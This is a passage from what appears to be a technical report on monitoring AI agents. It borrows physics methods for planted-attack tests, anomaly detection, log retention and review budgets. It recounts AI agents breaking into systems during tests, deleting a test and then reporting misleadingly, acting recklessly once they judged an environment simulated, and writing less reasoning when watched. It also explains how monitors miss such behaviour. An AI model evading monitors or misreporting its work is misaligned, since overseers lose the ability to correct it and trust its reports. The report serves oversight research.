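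GovAI wants companies to follow planted attacks through to human review and escalation, and to report how long detection takes. It also wants them to report what share of model output they monitor for each type of use. It asks that the planted attacks resemble those a misaligned model might attempt, since otherwise outsiders can learn very little from the results.

An example shows how much results can differ from one stage to the next. Suppose the developer plants five cases a week for a year. As before, the monitor catches 90% of them and the second stage keeps 80% of those. Each week, reviewers read 50 items chosen at random from a queue of about 176, and they recognise nine out of ten of the planted cases they read.

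| Stage | Planted cases left | Share of those planted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plants | 260 | 100% |
| Monitor flags | 234 | 90% |
| Second stage keeps | 187 | 72% |
| Reviewers read | 53 | 20% |
| Reviewers escalate | 48 | 18% |

The developer could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%, although only 18% of the planted attacks led to any response. Most of the drop between these figures occurs because reviewers run out of time, which no test of the monitor alone can show. The planted attacks take up about one review in 50 and measure the response rate to within about 5 percentage points. Reviewers must not know which cases are planted, or they may read them more carefully than the rest.

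These figures apply only to the kinds of traffic in which the developer plants its cases. Planted cases in monitored coding work would have revealed nothing about the sub-agents that deleted the jobs, which is why GovAI also asks for coverage by type of use. The delay before discovery also matters. Among the break-ins, it was about three months for the earliest incident found in July and about seven months for the one from January.

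Anthropic tested its whole monitoring pipeline on only five planted cases. The pipeline caught four, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate of about 28% to 99%. Anthropic's statements have also blurred the difference between testing one stage and testing the whole pipeline. On 10 April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update*, the company revised it to clarify that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system.

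Testing a component is still useful, and much cheaper because it needs no reviewers. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) describes a test of a monitor's prompt, the written instructions it receives. The researchers split a prompt of about 281 lines into 15 parts, then removed or shortened parts to see how the monitor's scores changed. They used 1,094 trajectories covering five kinds of failure, or around 220 for each kind. With that many, a detection rate near 90% would be accurate to about 4 percentage points. Such a test is a good way to choose between prompts, but it can't show whether anyone would read the resulting flags.

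### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

Planted cases test only what their designers thought of. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor failed on an attack that came with a plausible explanation. Suppose 30 of 100 real incidents include such an explanation, and a monitor catches 20% of those and 95% of the others. If none of the planted cases includes one, the developer will measure a recall of 95%, when the true recall is about 73%.

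Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap. None of its cybersecurity exercises had both given a model mixed evidence about whether the environment was real and set a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built simulations of this situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Transcripts from such simulations should make better planted cases than ones staff write by hand, since a model produced the reasoning in them. They are still imperfect, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

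Red-teamers can look for weaknesses the designers overlooked. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring, then reconsidered because it meant Anthropic already knew of worse vulnerabilities.

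Outside reviewers also depend on how much a company lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can question the company's reasoning, but they can't find incidents the company has missed. METR has much wider access for its investigation of the break-ins, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Preparing the transcripts for that investigation led to the discovery of the fourth incident.

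## Do the methods of physics carry over to AI agents?

Researchers have tried anomaly detection on agent runs, mostly since late 2025. Detectors that learn only from ordinary runs pick out failed ones better than chance, but they raise far too many false alarms to find a serious incident among millions of runs. Some of the reasons are specific to agents and also affect other methods from physics.

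### Anomaly scores for agent runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored 660 runs in which an agent served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The final state of the company's database showed whether the agent had done its job, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the conversation. Only 64 runs succeeded. Most failures were silent, meaning the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person, with a fluent reply and no error message.

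The main detector learns from successful runs alone. At each step it reads the agent's activations just before the agent acts. It compares each activation h with its mean μ and spread σ in the successful runs:

score of a step = √(average of ((h − μ) ÷ σ)²)

If a model had only two activations, and they were 1 and 3 spreads from their means, the score would be √((1 + 9) ÷ 2), or 2.2. The run gets the score of its most unusual step.

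The table compares this detector with simpler ones. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the agent's activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
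| A language model's judgement of whether the run failed | 0.433 |

Counting steps did nearly as well as the main detector, because agents that failed airline tasks tended to work longer before giving up. The language model labeled 99% of runs as failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure, but this ranking was no better than chance. Successful and failed runs can end with the same polite hand-off, so the conversation alone may not show whether the agent succeeded. For failures without even a tool error, the main detector's AUROC fell to 0.624.

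Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of successful runs. The developer with 10 million runs a week would get a million false positives a week at that rate. Even if the detector caught every incident, a flag would raise the odds that a run is a real incident by a factor of only 10, compared with 900 for the language-model monitor in the running example. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review.

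Other studies report better figures, but on data where anomalies are common. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 98% with labelled failures and 96% with a method that needs fewer labels. If 100 of 10 million runs were anomalous, a detector with 98% accuracy would make 200,000 mistakes, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

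*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. F1 is an average of precision and recall, so it too depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are anomalous, and a detector has 94% precision and 94% recall. Its false positive rate is then 6%. In the developer's traffic, it would flag 94 of the 100 serious incidents and 600,000 harmless runs, so its precision would be 0.016%.

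How researchers make the anomalies also matters. *TrajAD* (2026) creates them by altering good trajectories, so a detector trained on them could learn to recognise the alterations instead of genuine mistakes. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

The broadest comparison, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 methods on teams of agents solving escape-room puzzles. The researchers built each puzzle from small tasks with known answers, so they could label every action automatically. About one action in five was anomalous. The methods' performance varied with the model behind the agents. They also relied heavily on labelled examples, which a developer does not have for an incident nobody has described.

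### Unusual activity inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag cases where a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal process, without anyone first having to work out what that process is. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that this avoids reverse-engineering the whole model, which is currently intractable for large models. People can then investigate the flagged cases by other means.

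A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Their distance from the mean is about 2 when both are 2, but about 9 when one is 2 and the other is −2, even though each value is equally common on its own.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this score and many others on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, trained to have a deliberate quirk. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name ("Alice") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another ("Bob"). The detectors learned normal behavior from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob answers among harder questions.

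The same scoring method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the averages were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the earlier success had also come from an irrelevant clue, the name itself, which a detector could recognise when there was only one name of each kind. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

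CMS found that its anomaly methods often picked different events, so running several helped. Combining mechanistic detectors may help less, because tasks that were easy for one tended to be easy for the others. These detectors also need access to activations, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* warns an adversary can disguise.

### Patterns that no single conversation shows

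Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, looks for groups of similar conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic.
2. Software turns one of these descriptions into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
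3. A language model names and summarises each cluster.
4. Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that people can browse.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, 10 million would cost about $4,900, though agent runs would probably cost more because they are usually much longer than chats.

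Clio exposed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a cluster that physicists would call an overdensity. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that checked conversations one at a time could have scored every one correctly and still missed the abuse.

Anthropic also used Clio to find weaknesses in its safety classifiers. It had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where this rating disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A developer could use the same comparison on agent runs to decide which kinds of work need a better monitor.

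However, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If the developer's 100 serious incidents a week were all different, they would not form a cluster.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

CWoLa, the collider method described earlier, trains a classifier to tell apart two unlabelled sets of events, one of which contains more signal. A developer could try the same with transcripts from an old and a new version of a model. No published work appears to have done this with agent runs, so the following procedure is an inference from physics:

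1. Assign similar tasks to the two versions at random and collect the transcripts.
2. Train a classifier on half of the transcripts to guess which version produced each one.
3. Use it to score the other half, and have people read those it most confidently attributes to the new version.
4. Repeat the procedure on two random halves of the old version's transcripts. Any difference that turns up there is due to chance.

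Suppose each version completes 100,000 runs, and the agent falsely claims to have run a test in 100 of the old runs and 300 of the new ones. Each transcript might look normal by itself. But chance typically makes two such counts differ by about √400, or 20, so a classifier that detected these false claims would show a clear excess of 200.

An increase in rare incidents is much harder to detect. Suppose the old and new versions each complete 5 million runs, with 50 serious incidents for the old version and 100 for the new one. If 5,000 harmless runs in each set look much like the incidents, the counts of suspicious runs are 5,050 and 5,100. Counts of that size typically differ by about 100 by chance, so they can't reveal the increase of 50.

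CWoLa also requires the background to be the same in both sets, but two versions of a model may differ in vocabulary, formatting and length. A classifier could learn to recognise the new version by its style and ignore the differences that matter. Using only the tool calls would remove much of the style. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that needs only tool calls, which a company can collect at the network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. However, the classifier would then miss lies in the agent's final report. Either way, it would miss a problem that is equally common in both versions.

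Some existing work uses parts of this idea. Johnston and colleagues tested several detectors, one of which compares how likely an item is in a trusted set with how likely it is in an unlabelled mixture. CWoLa estimates the same kind of ratio. Detectors with access to the mixture did modestly better than those without. Researchers working on "model diffing" look for differences between whole models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model proposes descriptions of how two models' outputs differ, and researchers check the descriptions on data that the language model has not seen. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internals to find behaviours that nobody thought to test for, and presents this as a first step that needs rigorous follow-up checks.

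### Agent runs are not independent

Physicists can treat proton collisions as independent because one has no effect on the next, but agent runs may be linked by a shared user, codebase or set of instructions. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, four separate runs attacked the same real company after mistaking it for the same fictional target.

Random sampling still works under these conditions, because the calculation depends on how people draw the sample, not on how the runs are related. If a sample of 20,000 runs contains no incidents, the 95% upper limit on that week's incident rate is 0.015%. That limit is a weaker guide to the following week, when one new project could produce a thousand similar incidents.

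Comparisons between groups are less robust. A single project with 300 nearly identical runs could create the whole excess of 200 in the earlier example if it happened to use the new version of the model. The developer can avoid this by assigning whole projects to a version at random and counting affected projects instead of runs.

A more serious problem is harm spread over many sessions, each of which looks innocent. The best answer is for the monitor to score related runs together, which it can do if the records show which runs belong to the same account or project. Anthropic's staff examined runs together in this way when they investigated the keyword accounts. CMS likewise stores its Level-1 results for neighbouring crossings, which physicists needed to measure the losses from the calorimeter's timing fault.

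The known serious incidents at Anthropic have not required this so far. Anthropic found that each run involved a single Claude model that worked alone and did not try to coordinate with others. Monitoring single runs is therefore still worthwhile, even though it would miss a more patient agent.

### Nobody can simulate normal agent work

Physicists can simulate ordinary collisions accurately enough to predict what a selection rule will keep. No comparable simulation exists for agents, whose work depends on what people ask and how thousands of outside systems respond.

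The anomaly triggers at CMS learned from random samples of real collisions, and CATHODE learns the background from real events near the region it searches. A developer can similarly learn from a random sample of its own agents' runs. The developer needs a suitable reference set, which is harder to keep up to date than in physics because protons don't change from year to year.

Naagarajan and Streif found that a reference can be fragile. Their text-based detector had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when an open model did, even though the agent was the same. The AUROC of their activation-based detector changed little, from 0.781 to 0.810.

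What counts as normal behavior also depends on the agent's model. In the escape-room tests, DeepSeek-R1 got one kind of observation wrong more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 got it wrong in 0.2% of cases. A detector that had learned what was normal from one model would be badly calibrated for the other. Ma and colleagues designed their benchmark so that researchers can regenerate the data whenever new models appear, and a developer would likewise have to renew its reference set whenever it changed the agent's model.

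### Agents may notice that someone is watching

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, they were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

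Models sometimes take into account that they may be watched. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was reading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

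The most important difference between agents and collisions is that agents can change how they act or what they write, which could lower a monitor's recall. A trigger's recall stays the same as long as the detector and beams do. A good test result may also be weak evidence about real work if the model recognised that it was being tested.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by selecting ordinary runs at random, so that agents can't predict which ones people will read. They can also measure how agents react to monitoring by telling a random half of them about the monitor and comparing the two sets of runs, as in the search for an overdensity. This fails if the agents assume that someone is always watching, because both halves would then behave alike. Even so, AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

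### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A new particle interests physicists because it is new, but most new behaviour by agents is harmless, such as using an unfamiliar tool or working on an unusually long task. Even real mistakes may not matter much. In the escape-room tests, 8% to 30% of failed actions, depending on the model, happened in puzzles that the agents still solved.

The opposite error, missing harmful behaviour because it is common, is more worrying. When Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. An outlier detector trained on those runs would treat the attacks as ordinary and might flag the 18% of runs without a severely harmful action.

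The rate in real use is probably lower, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often agents meet such conditions outside tests. The models were also right that the environment was simulated.

A developer can still detect common harm by comparing one model with another. Someone who looked only at Mythos 5 would have no reason to call its behaviour unusual. Claude Opus 5, however, took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. With 150 runs per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is about ten times the difference that chance would typically produce.

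Comparing types of task can help in the same way. In about 0.025% of its training episodes (one in 4,000), Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface. In some of these tasks, flaws in the environment had made the intended solution unavailable.

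None of these comparisons can show whether a difference is harmful. A person or another model has to judge that, so an anomaly score is useful only as an early stage in a cascade, alongside a monitor that looks for known harms.

### Which design rules survive

Using several selections that depend on different information also works for agents. Anthropic found that the offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 break-in flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. In another incident, the monitor flagged the attack only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Removing the reasoning everywhere would therefore have exposed one attack and hidden the other, so a developer should run the monitor both with and without it.

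Weights and prescales also carry over unchanged, because they depend only on each run's chance of selection. But a measurement of recall can go out of date. CMS can keep using an efficiency measurement while the detector, beams and trigger settings stay much the same. A developer should repeat its planted test cases whenever it changes the monitor, the agent's model or the kind of work the agents do.

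Physicists' 5 sigma standard is harder to adopt because the usual formula assumes independent events and an accurate estimate of the background. Their other check, repeating the test on new data, works for agents too if the new runs come from different projects.

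## What should be logged, and for how long?

A developer needs stored records to correct a biased sample, run a better monitor on past activity or follow up a tip. Text costs so little to store that a developer can usually afford to log everything its own agents do and decide later what to read. Privacy restricts logging more than cost does, especially for customers' data.

### Four levels of detail

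Suppose the developer's 10 million trajectories a week average 100,000 tokens each, most of them tool results. At four bytes a token, the average trajectory takes up 400 kilobytes. The storage price in the table, $25 per terabyte per month, and the sizes of the three smaller records are also assumptions.

| What the developer keeps | Size per run | One week of runs | Storage for a month | A question it can answer later |
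|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 400 KB | 4 TB | $100 | Why did the agent do this, and was its final report true? |
| Tool calls without results | 40 KB | 400 GB | $10 | Which commands did it run, and on which systems? |
| Machine summary of 500 words | 3 KB | 30 GB | $0.75 | What was the task, and how did it seem to end? |
| Metadata and monitor scores | 1 KB | 10 GB | $0.25 | How many runs did this account start, and how did they score? |

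Reading the same text costs far more than storing it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens, so reading the week's trillion tokens once would cost $10 million, which is 100,000 times the cost of storing them for a month. A developer running its own model pays less than the list price, but even at a hundredth of that price, reading would cost 1,000 times as much as storage.

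The 4-terabyte figure is for a log that stores each piece of text once. A run with 50 steps of 2,000 tokens contains 100,000 tokens. If the developer saves every prompt in full, with all the earlier steps repeated, the log stores about 2.5 million tokens for that run, and the week's log grows to 100 terabytes. Screenshots could add a lot more.

The deleted integration test in Transluce's study shows how much each level of logging preserves. The full trajectory contains the deletion, the agent's reasoning about it and the agent's misleading final summary. Tool calls alone would show the deletion but not the misleading summary. A machine-generated summary of the run might repeat the agent's own account, and the metadata would show only that the run took place and its score.

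Summaries also limit later searches. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins started from web addresses and IP addresses, which a summary would probably have left out. CMS has the same problem with its scouting summaries.

Summaries don't save money either. A model has to read the whole run to write one, so the developer would spend millions of dollars to avoid a storage bill of $100 a month. Even if a monitor already reads every run, writing 700 extra tokens per run at Fable 5's output price of $50 per million would cost $350,000 a week. Summaries are useful for saving reviewers' time or for keeping text that is less sensitive than the full run.

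*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that logging every step would be impractically expensive for a company such as a bank. It recommends recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes uses, much as network engineers log one packet in 1,000. The argument is convincing for the cost of processing, but much less so for the cost of storing text. Logging one run in 1,000 would record one of the developer's serious incidents every ten weeks. The paper also points out that the records of one task may be scattered among several companies that don't share them, a problem that cheap storage doesn't solve.

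Privacy is a better reason to keep less data. Full trajectories can contain medical records or trade secrets, and tool calls can contain passwords. Even metadata, such as a project name and a date, may reveal that a bank is preparing a takeover. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agent logs, with rules on access and retention built in from the start.

### Deciding at the start, at the end or afterwards

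Software companies face a similar choice in distributed tracing, which records the path of a request through the machines that handle it. *The Benefit of Hindsight*, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, describes two common designs and proposes a third.

In head sampling, the system decides at random, as each request arrives, whether to record everything about it or nothing. Jaeger, a popular tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of requests by default, and some companies keep only 0.001%. This keeps overhead low, but the system chooses before anything has gone wrong, so it can't favor the requests that will fail.

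In tail sampling, the system records every request, sends the data to central collectors and decides which requests to keep once their outcomes are known. It can therefore keep all the errors and unusually slow requests. But it needs 100 times the collecting capacity of a system that head-samples 1% of requests, and it typically waits only about 10 seconds for the data to arrive.

Hindsight, the system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, uses retroactive sampling. They compare it to a dashboard camera that saves the last hour of footage when it detects a jolt. It works in four steps:

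1. Every machine writes detailed records of every request into its own memory, where they cost almost nothing.
2. Each request carries "breadcrumbs", which show which machines it has visited.
3. When one machine detects a symptom, such as an error, Hindsight follows the breadcrumbs and tells the other machines to send their part of the record.
4. New data eventually overwrite any records that Hindsight hasn't collected.

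In tests, Hindsight recovered complete records for more than 99% of the problem requests within 100 milliseconds of a symptom. It could also fetch related requests, such as those ahead of a slow one in the same queue. VictoriaMetrics (2026), which makes monitoring software, reports that retroactive sampling uses much less network traffic, processing and memory than tail sampling.

Hindsight works only for symptoms that software can detect and that appear soon after the cause, but harm from an agent may take longer to appear. For example, an agent could edit a clean-up script on Monday and finish normally, and the script could delete a customer's backups when it runs on Tuesday.

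| Design | When it decides | What remains on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 0.1% | Before the run starts | A full record, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 |
| Tail sampling | Seconds after the run ends | A full record only if the run already looked suspicious |
| Hindsight, using memory | When a symptom appears | Nothing, because newer data have overwritten the record |
| Retroactive sampling with 30 days of disk storage | When a symptom appears | A full record |

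The last design is affordable because agents produce little data relative to what they cost to run. Zhang and colleagues note that Facebook captured about a billion traces a day at several megabytes each, or several petabytes a day. The agents in the example produce 4 terabytes a week, so storing 30 days of full trajectories takes about 17 terabytes and costs the developer $430 a month.

The developer also has to find the right run among about 43 million. The developer can trace the damage to the script, so the log needs an index of which runs changed which files and systems. The log should also link each agent to any sub-agents it started, as Hindsight's breadcrumbs link machines.

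### Thirty days, six months or longer

A 30-day limit on keeping logs would not have been long enough for some of Anthropic's own incidents. Two of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests were discovered only about three and seven months later, after the records would have been deleted. A six-month limit would have preserved the records of the first but not the second.

Keeping every trajectory for five years would take about 1,040 terabytes and cost the developer $26,000 a month, still far less than the $1 million a week it might spend on a cheap model reader. The main reason to delete old trajectories is that they are sensitive and somebody could steal them. A compromise is to keep less detail as records age:

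| What the developer keeps | For how long | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every full trajectory | 30 days | 17 TB |
| Every run's tool calls | 6 months | 10 TB |
| Every run's metadata and scores | 5 years | 3 TB |
| Full trajectories of flagged runs | 5 years | 1 TB |
| A random 1% of full trajectories | 5 years | 10 TB |

This would cost a little over $1,000 a month. Without the random 1% sample, the only full trajectories older than 30 days would be flagged ones, and we could learn almost nothing from them about what the monitor missed. If there were 100 serious incidents a week, the sample would include about 52 of them a year, some of which nobody had noticed.

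### Customers who want nothing kept

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each prompt and response after processing the request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

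One such attack is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance. With 500 variations, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%

An attack that sends 500 near-copies of a request, nearly all of which fail, is obvious when the requests are viewed together. A safeguard that checks each request and keeps no record of it would miss the pattern.

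Attackers can also split up their work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Retention can protect customers too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer, and caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

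A fixed window still favours patient attackers, because if an attacker spread twelve steps evenly over a year, any 30-day window would contain only about one of them.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Customers in regulated industries objected for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company may have to notify all its customers and change contracts whenever another firm starts holding their data. Some companies must also follow strict rules on who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

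In August, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes Anthropic's system as a retreat after pressure from customers.

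Both systems can leave the records in storage the customer controls while automated checks look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to see the content. OpenAI's system sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI the category and severity but no content, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

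Anthropic's 30-day retention rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under it, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal applications until they move to the new system.

Customer-held logs are much better than none, because an investigator can still find out what happened if the customer agrees to share them. But the developer's staff can't read a sample to measure how many incidents the automated checks miss. If the customer is the attacker, the attacker also controls the evidence. And an attack on 50 organisations is harder to piece together when its records are in 50 separate stores.

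### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit decisions. None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
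|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

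Three articles set out the duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and to monitor the system in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that this covers only logs under the provider's control.
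- Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, a similar duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties to monitor the system and report risks and incidents.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the article doesn't mention transcripts or reasoning, so a provider could perhaps comply by logging events without the full text. In that case, deleting prompts after 30 days wouldn't necessarily conflict with the six-month rule.

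If a customer stores all the logs, the duty to keep them would fall mainly on the customer, because the provider has none under its control. Data-protection law also applies, and Article 19 allows it to set a different retention period. The EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check compliance, but the order can't recover data a company has already deleted.

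An AI company's internal coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the Act gives little guidance on logging them.

### What a log needs for later correction

A log can contain every word an agent wrote and still be useless for working out how often something happens. That takes some information about how each record came to be in the log, which adds very little to its size:

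| Field | What people can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, its parent run, the account and the project | Collect everything connected with one incident |
| Every selection rule's decision, including the ones that rejected the run | Use one selector to measure another's recall |
| The run's probability of being kept | Estimate how often something really happened |
| The monitor's version, instructions and threshold, and which parts of the run it read | Tell a change in the agents from a change in the monitor |
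| The monitor's score, even for runs it did not flag | Work out what a lower threshold would have flagged |
| Reviewers' verdicts and dates | Check dismissed flags and measure delays |

The developer should store the selection probability as a number at the time of selection, because settings change. Suppose it keeps a random 1% of runs in the first half of the year and 5% in the second, and the log contains 10 cases of some problem from the first half and 30 from the second. Those represent about 1,000 and 600 cases respectively, so the problem probably became less common even though the logged count tripled.

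Logging the monitor's version allows a similar check. If the number of flags doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 in the week the monitor is updated, staff can run the old version on that week's trajectories. If the old version flags about 10,000 of them, the increase probably came from the update rather than from a change in the agents' behavior.

Scores for runs that the monitor passed are useful when staff discover an incident it missed. If the incident scored 0.7 and the threshold was 0.9, staff can immediately count how many other runs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 and decide whether they have the capacity to examine them.

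A developer that stores only a sample of its agents' runs should keep or drop related runs together. Tracing systems do this with all the records of one request, because a partial set is of little use for finding the cause of a problem. If an agent has 20 sub-agents and the developer keeps each of the 21 runs independently with probability one half, the chance of keeping all of them is 0.5²¹, or about one in 2 million. Making a single choice for the whole group raises that chance to one half.

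Finally, the log must be independent of the system that blocks harmful activity, unlike the record of flags on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A developer can guard against this dependence by counting runs at a separate gateway that all requests to the model pass through. If the gateway counts 10 million runs in a week and the monitor reports scoring 9.6 million, staff know that 400,000 went unchecked, even though no alarm went off.

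Neither the agents nor the people whose work is logged should have permission to change the log. Anthropic, for example, logs every time a reviewer opens a customer's conversation, and reviewers can't alter that log.

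## How should a fixed review budget be divided?

A developer that stores every run can decide later which ones to read, but its reviewers' time is still limited. The best way to divide that time depends on whether the aim is to catch incidents or to estimate how many there are.

### Catching incidents and counting them

Suppose the developer sorts its 10 million weekly trajectories into three groups, and has a reader that can read 100,000 trajectories a week and recognises every incident in them. No such reader exists, but assuming one lets us study how to choose trajectories without also having to account for missed incidents in the ones we read.

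| Group | Trajectories | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive systems | 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ordinary coding | 2,900,000 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Routine tasks | 7,000,000 | 21 | 1 in 333,000 |

A reviewer catches the most incidents by starting with the group that has the highest incident rate and moving on only after reading everything in it. Here, that means using the whole budget on the sensitive systems, which yields 50 incidents. A random sample of the same size from all trajectories would yield about one.

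However, reading only the sensitive systems reveals nothing about the other 9.9 million trajectories, which contain half the incidents. To estimate the total, the reader has to sample every group and scale up what it finds. Write N for the number of trajectories in a group, n for the number read and p for the share with an incident. The estimated total is the sum, over the groups, of N × (incidents found ÷ n), and its variance is

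variance = sum of N²S² ÷ n, where S = √(p(1 − p))

S is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for a trajectory with an incident and 0 for any other. (The exact formula subtracts a small term that doesn't depend on how the readings are divided.)

One extra reading in a group lowers the variance by about N²S² ÷ n². If this amount is larger for one group than for another, moving a reading to the first group improves the estimate. The best division is therefore the one at which the amounts are equal, which means that N × S ÷ n is the same everywhere:

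n is proportional to N × S

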